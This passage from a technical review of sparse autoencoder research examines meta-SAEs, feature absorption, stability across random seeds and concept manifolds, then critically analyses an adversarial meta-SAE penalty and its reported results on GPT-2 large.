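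The unexplained 45% is just as ambiguous. Bart and colleagues write that Einstein is more than the sum of his meta-latents, and that the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may break down further. The figure is also an average, so some latents may decompose almost completely and others hardly at all. Explained variance also doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on synthetic data explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

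The 55% figure also weights every decoder direction equally, so a latent that fires on one token in ten counts as much as one that fires on one in a million. Another reader pointed out that a meta-SAE should therefore represent common concepts more coarsely, and rare ones more finely, than an ordinary SAE of the same size. Nanda found this plausible and added that training also rewards meta-SAEs for learning features that split a lot, since the seven "talk" latents, for example, count seven times. Part of the explained variance may therefore come from near-duplicates, which are easy to compress. The reader suggested fixing the equal weighting by sampling decoder directions in proportion to their average activation.

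The meta-SAE also uses only the latents' decoder directions, not when the latents fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two SAEs can both reconstruct perfectly and still contain a pair of latents with identical decoder directions that never fire on the same input, or a pair with perpendicular directions that always fire together in fixed proportion. The Einstein latent may write some of the "German" direction, but that does not mean the model treats every mention of Einstein as a mention of Germany.

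### Editing Tokyo

Interventions on the model are better evidence, because they test whether it responds to the parts separately. In the Tokyo and Paris experiment, Bart and colleagues used meta-latents to edit facts about Tokyo. The Tokyo latent had four meta-latents, for cities, names starting with T, Japan, and a suffix pattern. They removed the first three and added one from the Paris latent for words in Romance languages. They then rebuilt the latent from the edited set, scaled it to the usual length, and measured the probabilities GPT-2 small gave to different answers.

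| Comparison | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese against French | 930 to 1 for Japanese | 3.8 to 1 for French |
| Yen against euro | 43 to 1 for the yen | 5.9 to 1 for the euro |
| Japan against France | 330 to 1 for Japan | 2.7 to 1 for Japan |
| Asia against Europe | 11 to 1 for Asia | 3.5 to 1 for Asia |

The edit changed the answers for language and currency but not those for country and continent. However, it also reduced the odds for Japan over France by a factor of more than 100, even though the country was meant to stay the same. Even before the edit, the model gave "Japan" a probability of only about 1 in 70,000, so these comparisons are between answers it would almost never have produced. Rebuilding the latent also discards everything the meta-SAE failed to explain, which could account for part of the change.

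The researchers found this edit by trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents. With four to remove and four to add, there are 256 combinations, but these produced only four patterns of changed attributes. No combination changed the language alone. One edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "us", which Bart and colleagues admit is hard to explain. They tested only three cities and did not check what else the edits did to the model. This suggests that some meta-latents correspond to directions the model uses, but a search over random directions would have been a useful control.

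### Different seeds, different latents

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. The novel latents show that smaller SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAE casts doubt on atomicity. Researchers can test uniqueness separately by training the same SAE twice from different random starting weights, or seeds.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with different random seeds but the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximise average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Of the 32,768 latents, 42% were shared. For an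 SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others, and many of these had clear explanations.

Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. The gap is probably due mostly to the type of SAE, since theirs used an L1 penalty, and partly to size and a looser definition of a match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, directly compared types of SAE on GPT-2, using SAEs with 16,384 latents each. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

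| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

More training did not remove the instability. In the main TopK setup, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. However, removing unstable latents did less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

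Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they filled nearly the same region of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. SAEs trained with different seeds can reliably find the plane but use different directions inside it. This is consistent with *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where the best single predictor of whether a latent recurs was how crowded its direction is by neighbouring ones.

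Stability across seeds doesn't settle whether latents are atomic. The loss rewards the same compounds in every run, so a compound can be perfectly stable. The Einstein latent, for example, is a compound and came from an L1 SAE, the most stable type. A model could also have one true set of atomic features that SAEs fail to find consistently. Seed dependence is therefore a stronger argument against treating any one SAE's dictionary as the true list of features than against the existence of such a list.

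### Features that fill a curve or a surface

The plane in the toy model raises the possibility that some features have no preferred directions. Researchers call a feature a manifold if its values form a continuous curve or surface in activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an SAE to represent one. A small group of latents can span the whole space that contains the manifold, or many latents can each cover a small piece of it. If the pieces cover a uniform circle, rotating them all by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Training runs with different seeds could then learn different latents without any of them being wrong. A meta-SAE would class the pieces as compounds, as with the days of the week.

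Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, showed that L1 SAEs do cover a circle with dozens of latents, because each extra latent lowers the loss a little. They then asked what this does to a large dictionary. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that an SAE with $N$ latents finds grows only as

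$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only 6.3 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime. When they varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their angle, the SAEs stopped covering the circle piece by piece and the loss levelled off early.

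If manifolds are common, an atomic unit might be a whole plane or surface, and no list of single directions would be canonical. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that each SAE design assumes concepts are arranged in a certain way and misses those that aren't. Lewis Smith goes further in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, arguing that a network could work mostly with linear features that people cannot understand, or that features could be the wrong way to describe it.

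### The case for one atomic dictionary

Peng and colleagues defend the opposite view. Their theorem rules out any sparser dictionary that matches the activations exactly. It also shows that a smaller dictionary can match them exactly only by using at least twice as many latents on some inputs. Hu and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, a suitable SAE can identify the atoms. Both results assume that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against that assumption.

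Their experiments therefore matter more than the proof. Besides the latents that persisted across SAE sizes, they found that SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero. An earlier version of the work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicted that different models would share features. The evidence for this is weaker, since about 11,000 of 131,072 latents (8%) had a close match between the two embedding models.

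These matches use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, as most of the seed studies do. This is a loose standard for an atomic latent, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 share only 49% of their squared length. A latent could therefore count as persisting from one SAE to the next even if half of it changed.

Whereas Leask and colleagues used the meta-SAE to break latents of a large SAE into parts that resemble latents of a small one, Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest SAE as the atoms and describe those of smaller SAEs as "molecules". For example, one latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents mixed the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers, geometric transformations and the idea of change. The largest SAE had a separate latent for each. Peng and colleagues make a similar argument about manifolds, showing that small sets of ordinary features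 can trace the curves formed by dates and colours if the features tend to fire together.

So the fact that one dictionary can be decomposed into another doesn't by itself show which is more basic. The difference in sparsity may explain some of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' larger SAEs all had an L0 of about 43, while Peng and colleagues raised the L0 limit from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew. When Peng and colleagues gave their smaller SAEs a limit of 128 too, parent features were no longer temporarily lost. This suggests that a tight limit on L0 causes much of the splitting.

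A meta-SAE could help decide between the two views. A small meta-SAE trained on the decoder directions of very wide SAEs with a high enough L0 should do little better than one trained on random directions if those SAEs find atoms, and much better if they find compounds. Peng and colleagues report one result of this kind, for latents that detect words starting with "a" and a particular second letter. The median cosine similarity between these latents fell from 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. This favours atoms, but the result covers only 22 latents in one embedding model.

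## How the adversarial penalty works

In September 2024, Bart Bussmann, who co-wrote the meta-SAE post, commented on the forum LessWrong, where Chanin and colleagues had just announced their absorption results. He proposed training an SAE and a meta-SAE at the same time, against each other, "kind of like a GAN". In a GAN (generative adversarial network), one network generates data, such as images, and a second learns to distinguish it from real data. Each trains against the other's latest version. In Bussmann's version, the meta-SAE would learn to break down the SAE's decoder directions, and the SAE would learn directions that are hard to break down.

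Bussmann's example was a latent for the word "lion" that has absorbed "starts with L". Adversarial training might remove the "starts with L" component from its decoder direction, so that the general "starts with L" latent also fires on "lion". Bussmann expected this to worsen sparsity or reconstruction, because "lion" would then need two latents instead of one.

Joseph Bloom, who had supervised the absorption study and co-authored the meta-SAE work, replied that this was "the wrong way to go". Bloom thought the proposal relied even more on sparsity and a single decomposition, when the process that generates the data may have neither property. One alternative was a layered description that keeps both the SAE and the meta-SAE, with "lion" at one level and its parts at another. Another was to have many different decompositions and a quick way to choose one for a given question. Bussmann answered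 that the field needed either methods that find more atomic features or a fuller picture of what SAEs learn at different levels of abstraction, and that both were worth pursuing.

If the assumptions of Peng and colleagues hold, a single sparsest decomposition exists, which supports Bussmann. But they also prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a dictionary recovers the most common atomic features as long as its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. An ordinary SAE with the right sparsity would then find atomic latents without an adversary, which weakens the case for Bussmann's proposal. The adversary would be most useful if a single decomposition exists but researchers set the limit on active latents too low.

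Predictability minimization is a much older method with a similar adversarial setup. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019) describes an encoder that turns data into a code with several units, and a separate predictor that learns to guess each unit from all the others. The encoder learns to make these guesses fail. Ideally, the units become independent, so if a unit is on for a quarter of inputs, the predictor's best answer is always 0.25. This method concerns when units are active, whereas Bussmann's concerns the directions that latents write.

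### The penalty and the training loop

Levinson turned the idea into a working method in April 2026. Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $\hat d_i$ the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it. The penalty for that latent is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad r_i = \|d_i - \hat d_i\|$$

The penalty is 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs the direction perfectly, and it falls towards 0 as the error $r_i$ grows. The constant $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly it falls. The SAE's full loss adds the average penalty over all $n$ latents to the usual terms:

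$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ contains the reconstruction error and a term that revives dead latents. It has no sparsity penalty because BatchTopK sets L0 directly. Levinson chose BatchTopK after comparing it with JumpReLU, in which each latent learns its own activation threshold. BatchTopK gave lower reconstruction error with and without the adversary.

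A simpler penalty that compares decoder directions in pairs would be very small for some compound directions. For example, a direction made of eight perpendicular directions in equal parts has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with each of them, but a meta-SAE that is allowed to combine eight directions can reconstruct it exactly.

For GPT-2 large, the SAE has 20,480 latents with an average of 64 active per token. The meta-SAE has 1,800 meta-latents with an average of eight active per decoder direction.

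1. Run the SAE on a batch of GPT-2 activations and compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$.
2. Run all 20,480 decoder directions through the meta-SAE, leaving its weights unchanged, and compute the penalty $p_i$ for each.
3. Add $\lambda_2$ times the average penalty to the loss and update the SAE, treating each reconstruction $\hat d_i$ as a constant.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the SAE has had ten updates.
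5. Use the current decoder directions as training data and give the meta-SAE five updates that reduce its reconstruction error.
6. Return to step 1, and stop when the SAE has trained on 100 million tokens.

Leask and colleagues trained their diagnostic meta-SAE for 2,000 passes over a fixed dictionary. Levinson's meta-SAE has to keep up with a dictionary that changes between its updates. If it falls behind, its errors are too large, and compound features score as if they were atomic.

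### Which way the gradient pushes

With $\hat d_i$ held constant, the gradient of the penalty is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial d_i} = -\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, p_i\,(d_i - \hat d_i)$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with learning rate $\eta$ the penalty changes the decoder direction by

$$\Delta d_i = \eta\,\frac{2\lambda_2}{n\sigma^2}\,p_i\,(d_i - \hat d_i)$$

The vector $d_i - \hat d_i$ points from the reconstruction to the actual direction, so the update moves the direction further from its reconstruction. Levinson uses Adam, which also rescales each step, but the basic effect is the same.

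The penalty contains no encoder weights, so it has no direct effect on when latents fire. Suppose it removes "starts with L" from the lion latent's decoder direction. The SAE's reconstruction of "lion" then lacks that component, and only the resulting reconstruction error pushes the encoder to activate the general "starts with L" latent. Because BatchTopK limits how many latents can fire across a batch, the general latent must displace another one, and the SAE will learn this only if it improves reconstruction overall.

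Levinson treats $\hat d_i$ as a constant, whereas in an ordinary GAN the generator's gradient passes through the discriminator. The two approaches are equivalent in the ideal case where the meta-SAE always uses the same few meta-latents for a direction and combines them optimally, because $\hat d_i$ is then an orthogonal projection and the gradient of the squared error is $2(d_i - \hat d_i)$ either way. But a real meta-SAE has a one-layer encoder that can pick the wrong meta-latents. A gradient through that encoder could train the SAE to cause such mistakes, which would lower the penalty without making any latent more atomic. Treating $\hat d_i$ as a constant removes that gradient, although a direction can still drift into a region where the meta-SAE happens to perform badly.

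### Perfect compounds receive no push

Many SAE designs keep every decoder direction at length 1, so an update can only rotate it. To find the rotating part of the push, assume again that $\hat d_i$ is an orthogonal projection and write $e = d - \hat d$ for the error, dropping the index. Because $e$ is perpendicular to $\hat d$, its component along $d$ is

$$e \cdot d = e \cdot (\hat d + e) = r^2$$

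That component would only change the length of $d$. By Pythagoras, the rest of $e$ has length $\sqrt{r^2 - r^4} = r\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Leaving out $\lambda_2$, $n$ and the learning rate, the rotating push is

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\; r\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The table gives the penalty and then the push for the three values of $\sigma^2$ that Levinson tried.

| Share of squared length the meta-SAE reconstructs | $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | $\sigma^2 = 1$ | $\sigma^2 = 3$ |
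|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00, push 0 | 1.00, push 0 | 1.00, push 0 |
| 90% | 0.72, push 1.43 | 0.90, push 0.54 | 0.97, push 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.19, push 0.63 | 0.61, push 0.61 | 0.85, push 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.05, push 0.10 | 0.41, push 0.24 | 0.74, push 0.15 |
| 0% | 0.04, push 0 | 0.37, push 0 | 0.72, push 0 |

A latent that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly has the highest penalty but receives no push, because there is no error to give the push a direction. The latent can still move, because for small errors the push is proportional to $r$, so the penalty amplifies any slight disturbance from the reconstruction loss unless the meta-SAE catches up. But the most obvious compounds will be the slowest to start moving.

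A small $\sigma^2$ concentrates the push on latents already close to their reconstructions, and a large one spreads a weaker push more evenly. When $\sigma^2$ is large, $p$ is close to $1 - r^2/\sigma^2$, and the strength of the penalty depends mainly on $\lambda_2/\sigma^2$, so raising $\sigma^2$ weakens the penalty much as lowering $\lambda_2$ would. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, the value Levinson selected, the push peaks when the meta-SAE reconstructs about 71% of the squared length. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance on GPT-2 small. If Levinson's did about as well, the typical latent would receive close to the maximum push.

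Levinson describes the penalty as close to 0 for a latent that is new to the meta-SAE. With directions of length 1, that is true only for small $\sigma^2$. A completely new direction scores 0.37 at $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 0.72 at $\sigma^2 = 3$. The constant part of the penalty doesn't harm training, because only differences in the penalty affect the gradient, but it makes the average penalty hard to interpret as a measure of how atomic a dictionary is.

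The penalty also pushes a latent toward whatever the meta-SAE failed to reconstruct, which may not be a feature. Suppose the lion latent consists almost entirely of "starts with L" and "lion", plus a small arbitrary component. If the meta-SAE reconstructs both features and misses only the arbitrary component, the penalty enlarges that component. The latent becomes harder to decompose but is still just as much a compound of the two features. The penalty alone cannot distinguish between removing a feature from a latent and adding noise to it, but the reconstruction loss counteracts the added noise, which makes the SAE's output worse.

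### Directions that can change length

Levinson never states whether the decoder directions have length 1. This constraint is common, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use it for the baseline SAE in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. It stops an SAE from lowering its L1 penalty by rescaling, but BatchTopK has no L1 penalty and can work without the constraint.

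The adversarial penalty brings the rescaling loophole back. If a latent's decoder direction has length 1 and the meta-SAE's reconstruction misses 10% of its squared length, the penalty at $\sigma^2 = 1$ is $\exp(-0.1) = 0.90$. Multiplying all decoder directions by five and dividing all activations by five leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The same latents also stay active, because BatchTopK depends only on how the activations rank. If the meta-SAE adapts to the new scale and still misses 10%, the squared error rises from 0.1 to 2.5 and the penalty drops to 0.08, even though no direction has become more atomic.

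The gradient pushes training towards this loophole because one component, of size $r^2$, lengthens the decoder direction. Rescaling alone would leave the reconstruction error unchanged, but the joint SAE's error rose in Levinson's experiments, so the loophole cannot explain all of the results. It could still have weakened the penalty during training. Anyone reproducing the method can close the loophole by fixing the length at 1 or dividing each error by the length of its decoder direction.

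### Parent and child under the penalty

The absorption example, with parent $P$ ("starts with S") and child $C$ ("is the word *short*"), shows when the penalty helps. The clean dictionary has latents for $P$ and $C$, while the dictionary with absorption has $P$ and the absorbing latent $(P+C)/\sqrt{2}$.

If the meta-SAE contains only $P$, it reconstructs the parent perfectly, so the parent's penalty is 1. It reconstructs half the squared length of the absorbing latent, whose penalty is $\exp(-0.5) = 0.61$ at $\sigma^2 = 1$, and none of the clean child, whose penalty is $\exp(-1) = 0.37$. The penalty is therefore lower for the clean child than for the absorbing latent, as Bussmann hoped. The gradient also rotates the absorbing latent in the right direction, towards $C$, because the part that the meta-SAE fails to reconstruct is $C/\sqrt{2}$.

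Other meta-dictionaries give different results.

| Meta-SAE contains | Penalty on $P$ | Penalty on $C$ | Penalty on $(P+C)/\sqrt{2}$ | Average, clean | Average, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $P$ | 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Only $(P+C)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Only $C$ | 0.37 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| $P$ and $C$, usable together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
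| $P$ and $C$, one at a time | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.80 |

With both $P$ and $C$, the meta-SAE reconstructs every latent exactly. The penalty is then 1 for every latent, so it pushes none of them to change and gives the clean dictionary no advantage over the one with absorption. With only $C$, or with a limit of one meta-latent per direction, the penalty favours absorption.

Whenever the meta-SAE contains $P$, the parent gets the maximum penalty even though it is atomic. This contradicts the first definition of atomic in this report. The parent counts as easy to rebuild only because the meta-SAE contains a copy of it, and the meta-SAE needs that copy to expose the absorbing latent. An exact copy does not push the parent, but an approximate copy pushes it away from the direction that the language model uses.

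How much the SAE gives up to avoid absorption depends on $\lambda_2$. Replacing the absorbing latent with the clean child lowers that latent's penalty by 0.24. With Levinson's selected value, $\lambda_2 = 0.3$, and 20,480 latents, the loss falls by $0.3 \times 0.24 / 20{,}480$. The average latent fires on one token in 320. The change therefore pays off if it raises the reconstruction error on those tokens by less than

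$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.24 \times 320}{20{,}480} \approx 0.0011$$

The ordinary SAE's average error is 0.097. If Levinson reports this on the same scale as the training loss, the penalty could raise the error on those tokens by at most about 1%. For a latent that fires a tenth as often, the limit is ten times higher, about 12%. Tripling $\lambda_2$ triples both limits, and Levinson's other values for $\lambda_2$, 0.1 and 1.0, cover a tenfold range.

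### How large the adversary should be

From the table, a small meta-SAE looks attractive because it should contain shared parents and leave out individual children. Suppose the SAE has a latent for "starts with S" and ten latents for particular words, each of which has absorbed the "starts with S" feature. A meta-latent for $P$ explains all of the parent and half of each child, which is 6 of the eleven directions' total squared length of 11. A meta-latent for what is unique to one word explains only 0.5. A meta-SAE with room for one direction here would therefore learn something very close to $P$.

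With eleven meta-latents, the meta-SAE could learn the SAE's own latents, as Bart and colleagues expect of any meta-SAE as large as its SAE. Every penalty would then be 1, and the push would disappear. A meta-SAE that is far too small reconstructs almost nothing, and the directions it misses entirely also receive no rotating push.

The right size therefore depends on how many shared directions the dictionary has, which nobody knows in advance. Real hierarchies also have more than two levels. For example, "dog" is a child of "animal" but a parent of "labrador" and "poodle". A meta-SAE that learns "dog" to account for the breeds will also penalise a clean "dog" latent. If the meta-SAE has learned both "animal" and "dog", the penalty cannot distinguish the clean latent from one that has absorbed "animal".

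Once the ten word latents no longer contain $P$, a meta-latent for $P$ explains only the parent, for a total of 1, and a meta-latent for any one of the words explains just as much. If the meta-SAE replaces $P$ with a more useful direction, the parent's penalty falls, but so does the pressure that kept $P$ out of the word latents. Absorption could then return until $P$ is useful enough for the meta-SAE to learn again, which is one way the alternating training might fail to converge.

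Levinson's meta-dictionary is about 9% the size of the SAE's dictionary. Levinson based this size on earlier meta-SAE work, where the ratio was about 5%, and did not test others. The number of active meta-latents also matters, and Levinson's average of eight is twice that of Leask and colleagues. If the average is too low, the meta-SAE cannot combine all the parts of a compound, so the compound scores as more atomic than its parts, as in the last row of the table. Raising the average lets the meta-SAE detect larger compounds, but also lets it approximate directions that merely lie near several others. Since 1,800 meta-latents are more than enough to span GPT-2 large's 1,280 dimensions, the limit on active meta-latents may be the only thing that stops the meta-SAE from reconstructing every latent.

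## What joint training achieved on GPT-2 large and Gemma 2 9B

Levinson compared SAEs trained against a meta-SAE (joint SAEs) with SAEs trained on the same data without one (solo SAEs). On GPT-2 large, the joint SAE's latents fired together a little less and a language model described them a little more accurately, but reconstruction was worse. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain most of the drop in co-firing, and neither result directly measures whether the latents are harder to decompose.

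### The experiment on GPT-2 large

Levinson trained on activations from layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with the dictionary sizes, L0 and amount of data given earlier for the training loop. Levinson selected $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ from three values of each.

| | Solo SAE | Joint SAE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size of $\varphi$ | 0.00227 | 0.00210 | −7.5% |
| Fuzzing score | 0.230 | 0.248 | +7.6% |
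| Reconstruction error (L2) | 0.097 | 0.106 | +9.3% |
| Cross-entropy overhead | 2.5% | 3.1% | +0.6 points |
| Dead latents | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The solo SAE adds 0.087 nats to GPT-2's loss and the joint SAE adds about 0.108, so the penalty increases the added loss by roughly a quarter. Levinson calls the drop in reconstruction quality modest, which is accurate relative to GPT-2's total loss, and suggests $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ where the drop matters.

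Levinson also argues that the extra error is "essentially invisible" because the activations have an average length of 133, which makes an error of 0.097 only 0.07% of that length. This comparison probably mixes two scales. An SAE with an error of 0.07% would be almost perfect and should barely affect the model's predictions. If 0.097 is instead the mean squared error per entry of a 1,280-entry vector, the error has a typical length of about 11, or 8% of the average activation length.

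### What the phi coefficient measures here

The value of $\varphi$ is 0 when two latents fire together as often as chance predicts. To compute it, Levinson gave each latent a fixed firing threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens to match the latent's usual firing rate under BatchTopK. The mean $|\varphi|$ is an average over about 209 million pairs of latents.

Most of these pairs have almost nothing to do with each other. Two latents that each fire on one token in 320, the average rate, but never fire together have

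$$\varphi = -\frac{1/320}{1 - 1/320} \approx -0.0031$$

which is further from 0 than the average pair in either SAE. On 35 million tokens, the number Levinson used to compare firing rates, two average latents would fire together about 342 times by chance. A $|\varphi|$ of 0.00227 means about 250 more or fewer coincidences than that. The improvement from joint training amounts to about 19 coincidences.

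A few pairs can change more than the average suggests. About 76% of pairs have a negative $\varphi$, and the strongest positive values reach about 0.13. Levinson found that joint training reduced the positive values and left the negative ones almost unchanged, as expected if the penalty separates latents that share structure. In partial support of this reasoning, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that latents with similar decoder directions tend to have a higher $\varphi$, although less so in the model's first layer than in a later one. Moving directions apart could therefore plausibly change which latents fire together.

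But a lower $|\varphi|$ can also come from absorption, which the penalty was supposed to prevent. In the earlier example, separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" have a $\varphi$ of 0.40. If the "short" latent absorbs the general feature, the two latents never fire together and $\varphi$ becomes −0.11. Levinson reports this kind of drop in $|\varphi|$ as a gain in atomicity.

Merging has a similar effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses a simplified SAE and finds that when concepts occur together often enough, the SAE can reduce its error by merging them into one latent. The dictionary then no longer contains the pair of latents that fired together. Positive values of $\varphi$ could therefore fall because latents have become purer or because they have become more compound.

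Levinson considers whether the joint latents just fire less often, and replies that $\varphi$ already corrects for firing rates, but the correction is only partial. For two latents that never fire together, halving both firing rates halves $|\varphi|$. BatchTopK fixes the average firing rate but not its distribution across latents, and a more uneven distribution lowers the mean $|\varphi|$ of such pairs. A 3.8% fall in the average square root of the firing rate would lower that mean by 7.5%. Levinson describes the two firing-rate distributions as comparable, which may not be precise enough to rule out a change of that size. A better reply is that the change in $\varphi$ occurred among the positive values, where this effect should matter less.

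Dead or nearly dead latents would also lower the average, since they contribute little or nothing to it. Levinson rules this out by showing that the joint SAE has no dead latents and no long tail of latents that almost never fire.

### How much could be chance

The comparison depends heavily on which solo SAE is the baseline. Levinson's baseline has a mean $|\varphi|$ of 0.00227, but four other independently trained solo SAEs average 0.00215. Against those four, the joint SAE's reduction is about 2.3% instead of 7.5%. Levinson's baseline differs from their average by 0.00012, more than twice the 0.00005 difference between that average and the joint SAE.

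The reported $|\varphi|$ is also biased low, because Levinson selected $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$ for their low $|\varphi|$ and then reported that same $|\varphi|$ as the result. Three values of each give up to nine settings. Suppose the penalty had no effect and $|\varphi|$ varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.00005. The lowest of nine runs would fall about 0.00007 below the average by luck, which is more than the joint SAE's advantage over the four solo SAEs. Retraining the selected setting with several new seeds would remove this bias.

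Levinson found no systematic reduction in controls with $\lambda_2 = 0$ and takes this as evidence that the penalty, not the joint architecture, is responsible. In these controls, the meta-SAE still trains but does not affect the main SAE, which is effectively another solo SAE. The controls are therefore useful for estimating the variation between runs, but they could hardly have shown an effect of the architecture.

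The evidence would be stronger if the effect increased steadily with $\lambda_2$, but the trend reverses at $\lambda_2 = 1.0$, where the method fails. This contradicts Levinson's claim that the effect "scales monotonically", and Levinson's recommended range stops at 0.3. The effect could still be real, since a penalty that overpowers the reconstruction loss could push latents towards meaningless directions that are hard to rebuild. But with so few values of $\lambda_2$, it is hard to tell a real effect that peaks at 0.3 from a lucky run at that value.

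### Fuzzing scores

Levinson's second measure is how well a language model can describe the latents. It comes from the automatic pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. One language model reads passages that activate a latent, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description. A second model gets the description and a new set of passages. In a test called fuzzing, tokens are marked correctly in some of these passages and incorrectly in others, and the model has to tell which are correct. In a related test called detection, no tokens are marked, and the model judges whether each passage as a whole activates the latent.

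In Levinson's version, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the descriptions. To make a false example, Levinson replaced the most strongly activating tokens with random ones, and the model had to pick the real example. The score is probably the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so that guessing gives 0, because scores near 0.2 would be worse than guessing if they were the share of right answers alone. If so, the model was right 61.5% of the time for the solo SAE, which scored 0.230, and 62.4% for the joint SAE, which scored 0.248. The 7.6% improvement in score is then less than one percentage point of accuracy.

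Both accuracies are low. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median of 76% for ordinary fuzzing with SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but Levinson's looks easier, because a random token often makes a sentence visibly wrong even to a reader without a description. It is unclear why the model did not do better.

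The evidence on fuzzing is mixed. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 descriptions, and fuzzing scores matched those ratings better than the other automatic scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.59 for detection. But in an earlier blog post, from July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group that developed the pipeline, reported that its scoring model "utterly fails" on examples with the wrong tokens marked, and suspected that the task was too hard.

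Levinson gives a p-value of $5 \times 10^{-16}$ for the improvement. Levinson paired joint latents one-to-one with solo latents, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximize the overall similarity of their decoder directions. The joint latent scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs. The p-value is tiny because there are so many pairs. If all 20,456 pairs entered the test, the p-value corresponds to an average gain of about 0.06 standard deviations.

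That p-value also treats each pair of latents as a separate experiment, although all the latents come from the same two training runs. It is good evidence that these two dictionaries differ in average score, but it cannot show that two new dictionaries would differ in the same direction. Fuzzing scores for the other solo SAEs would help by showing how much the average varies between seeds.

Levinson paired 99.9% of the latents but does not state how similar two directions had to be to count as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds, found that a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Levinson's threshold was probably much lower than 0.7, unless both SAEs started from the same weights. Low thresholds produce pairs with little in common. In one example from Paulo and Belrose, the algorithm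 paired a latent for country names in US Supreme Court citations with one for characters inside longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. Such pairs hardly affect the average scores, which cover nearly the whole dictionary either way, but they make the 51.6% hard to interpret.

Levinson responds to two other explanations for the fuzzing gain, one more convincingly than the other. The stronger response rules out the explanation that the joint SAE scores higher because it reconstructs activations better, since it reconstructs them worse.

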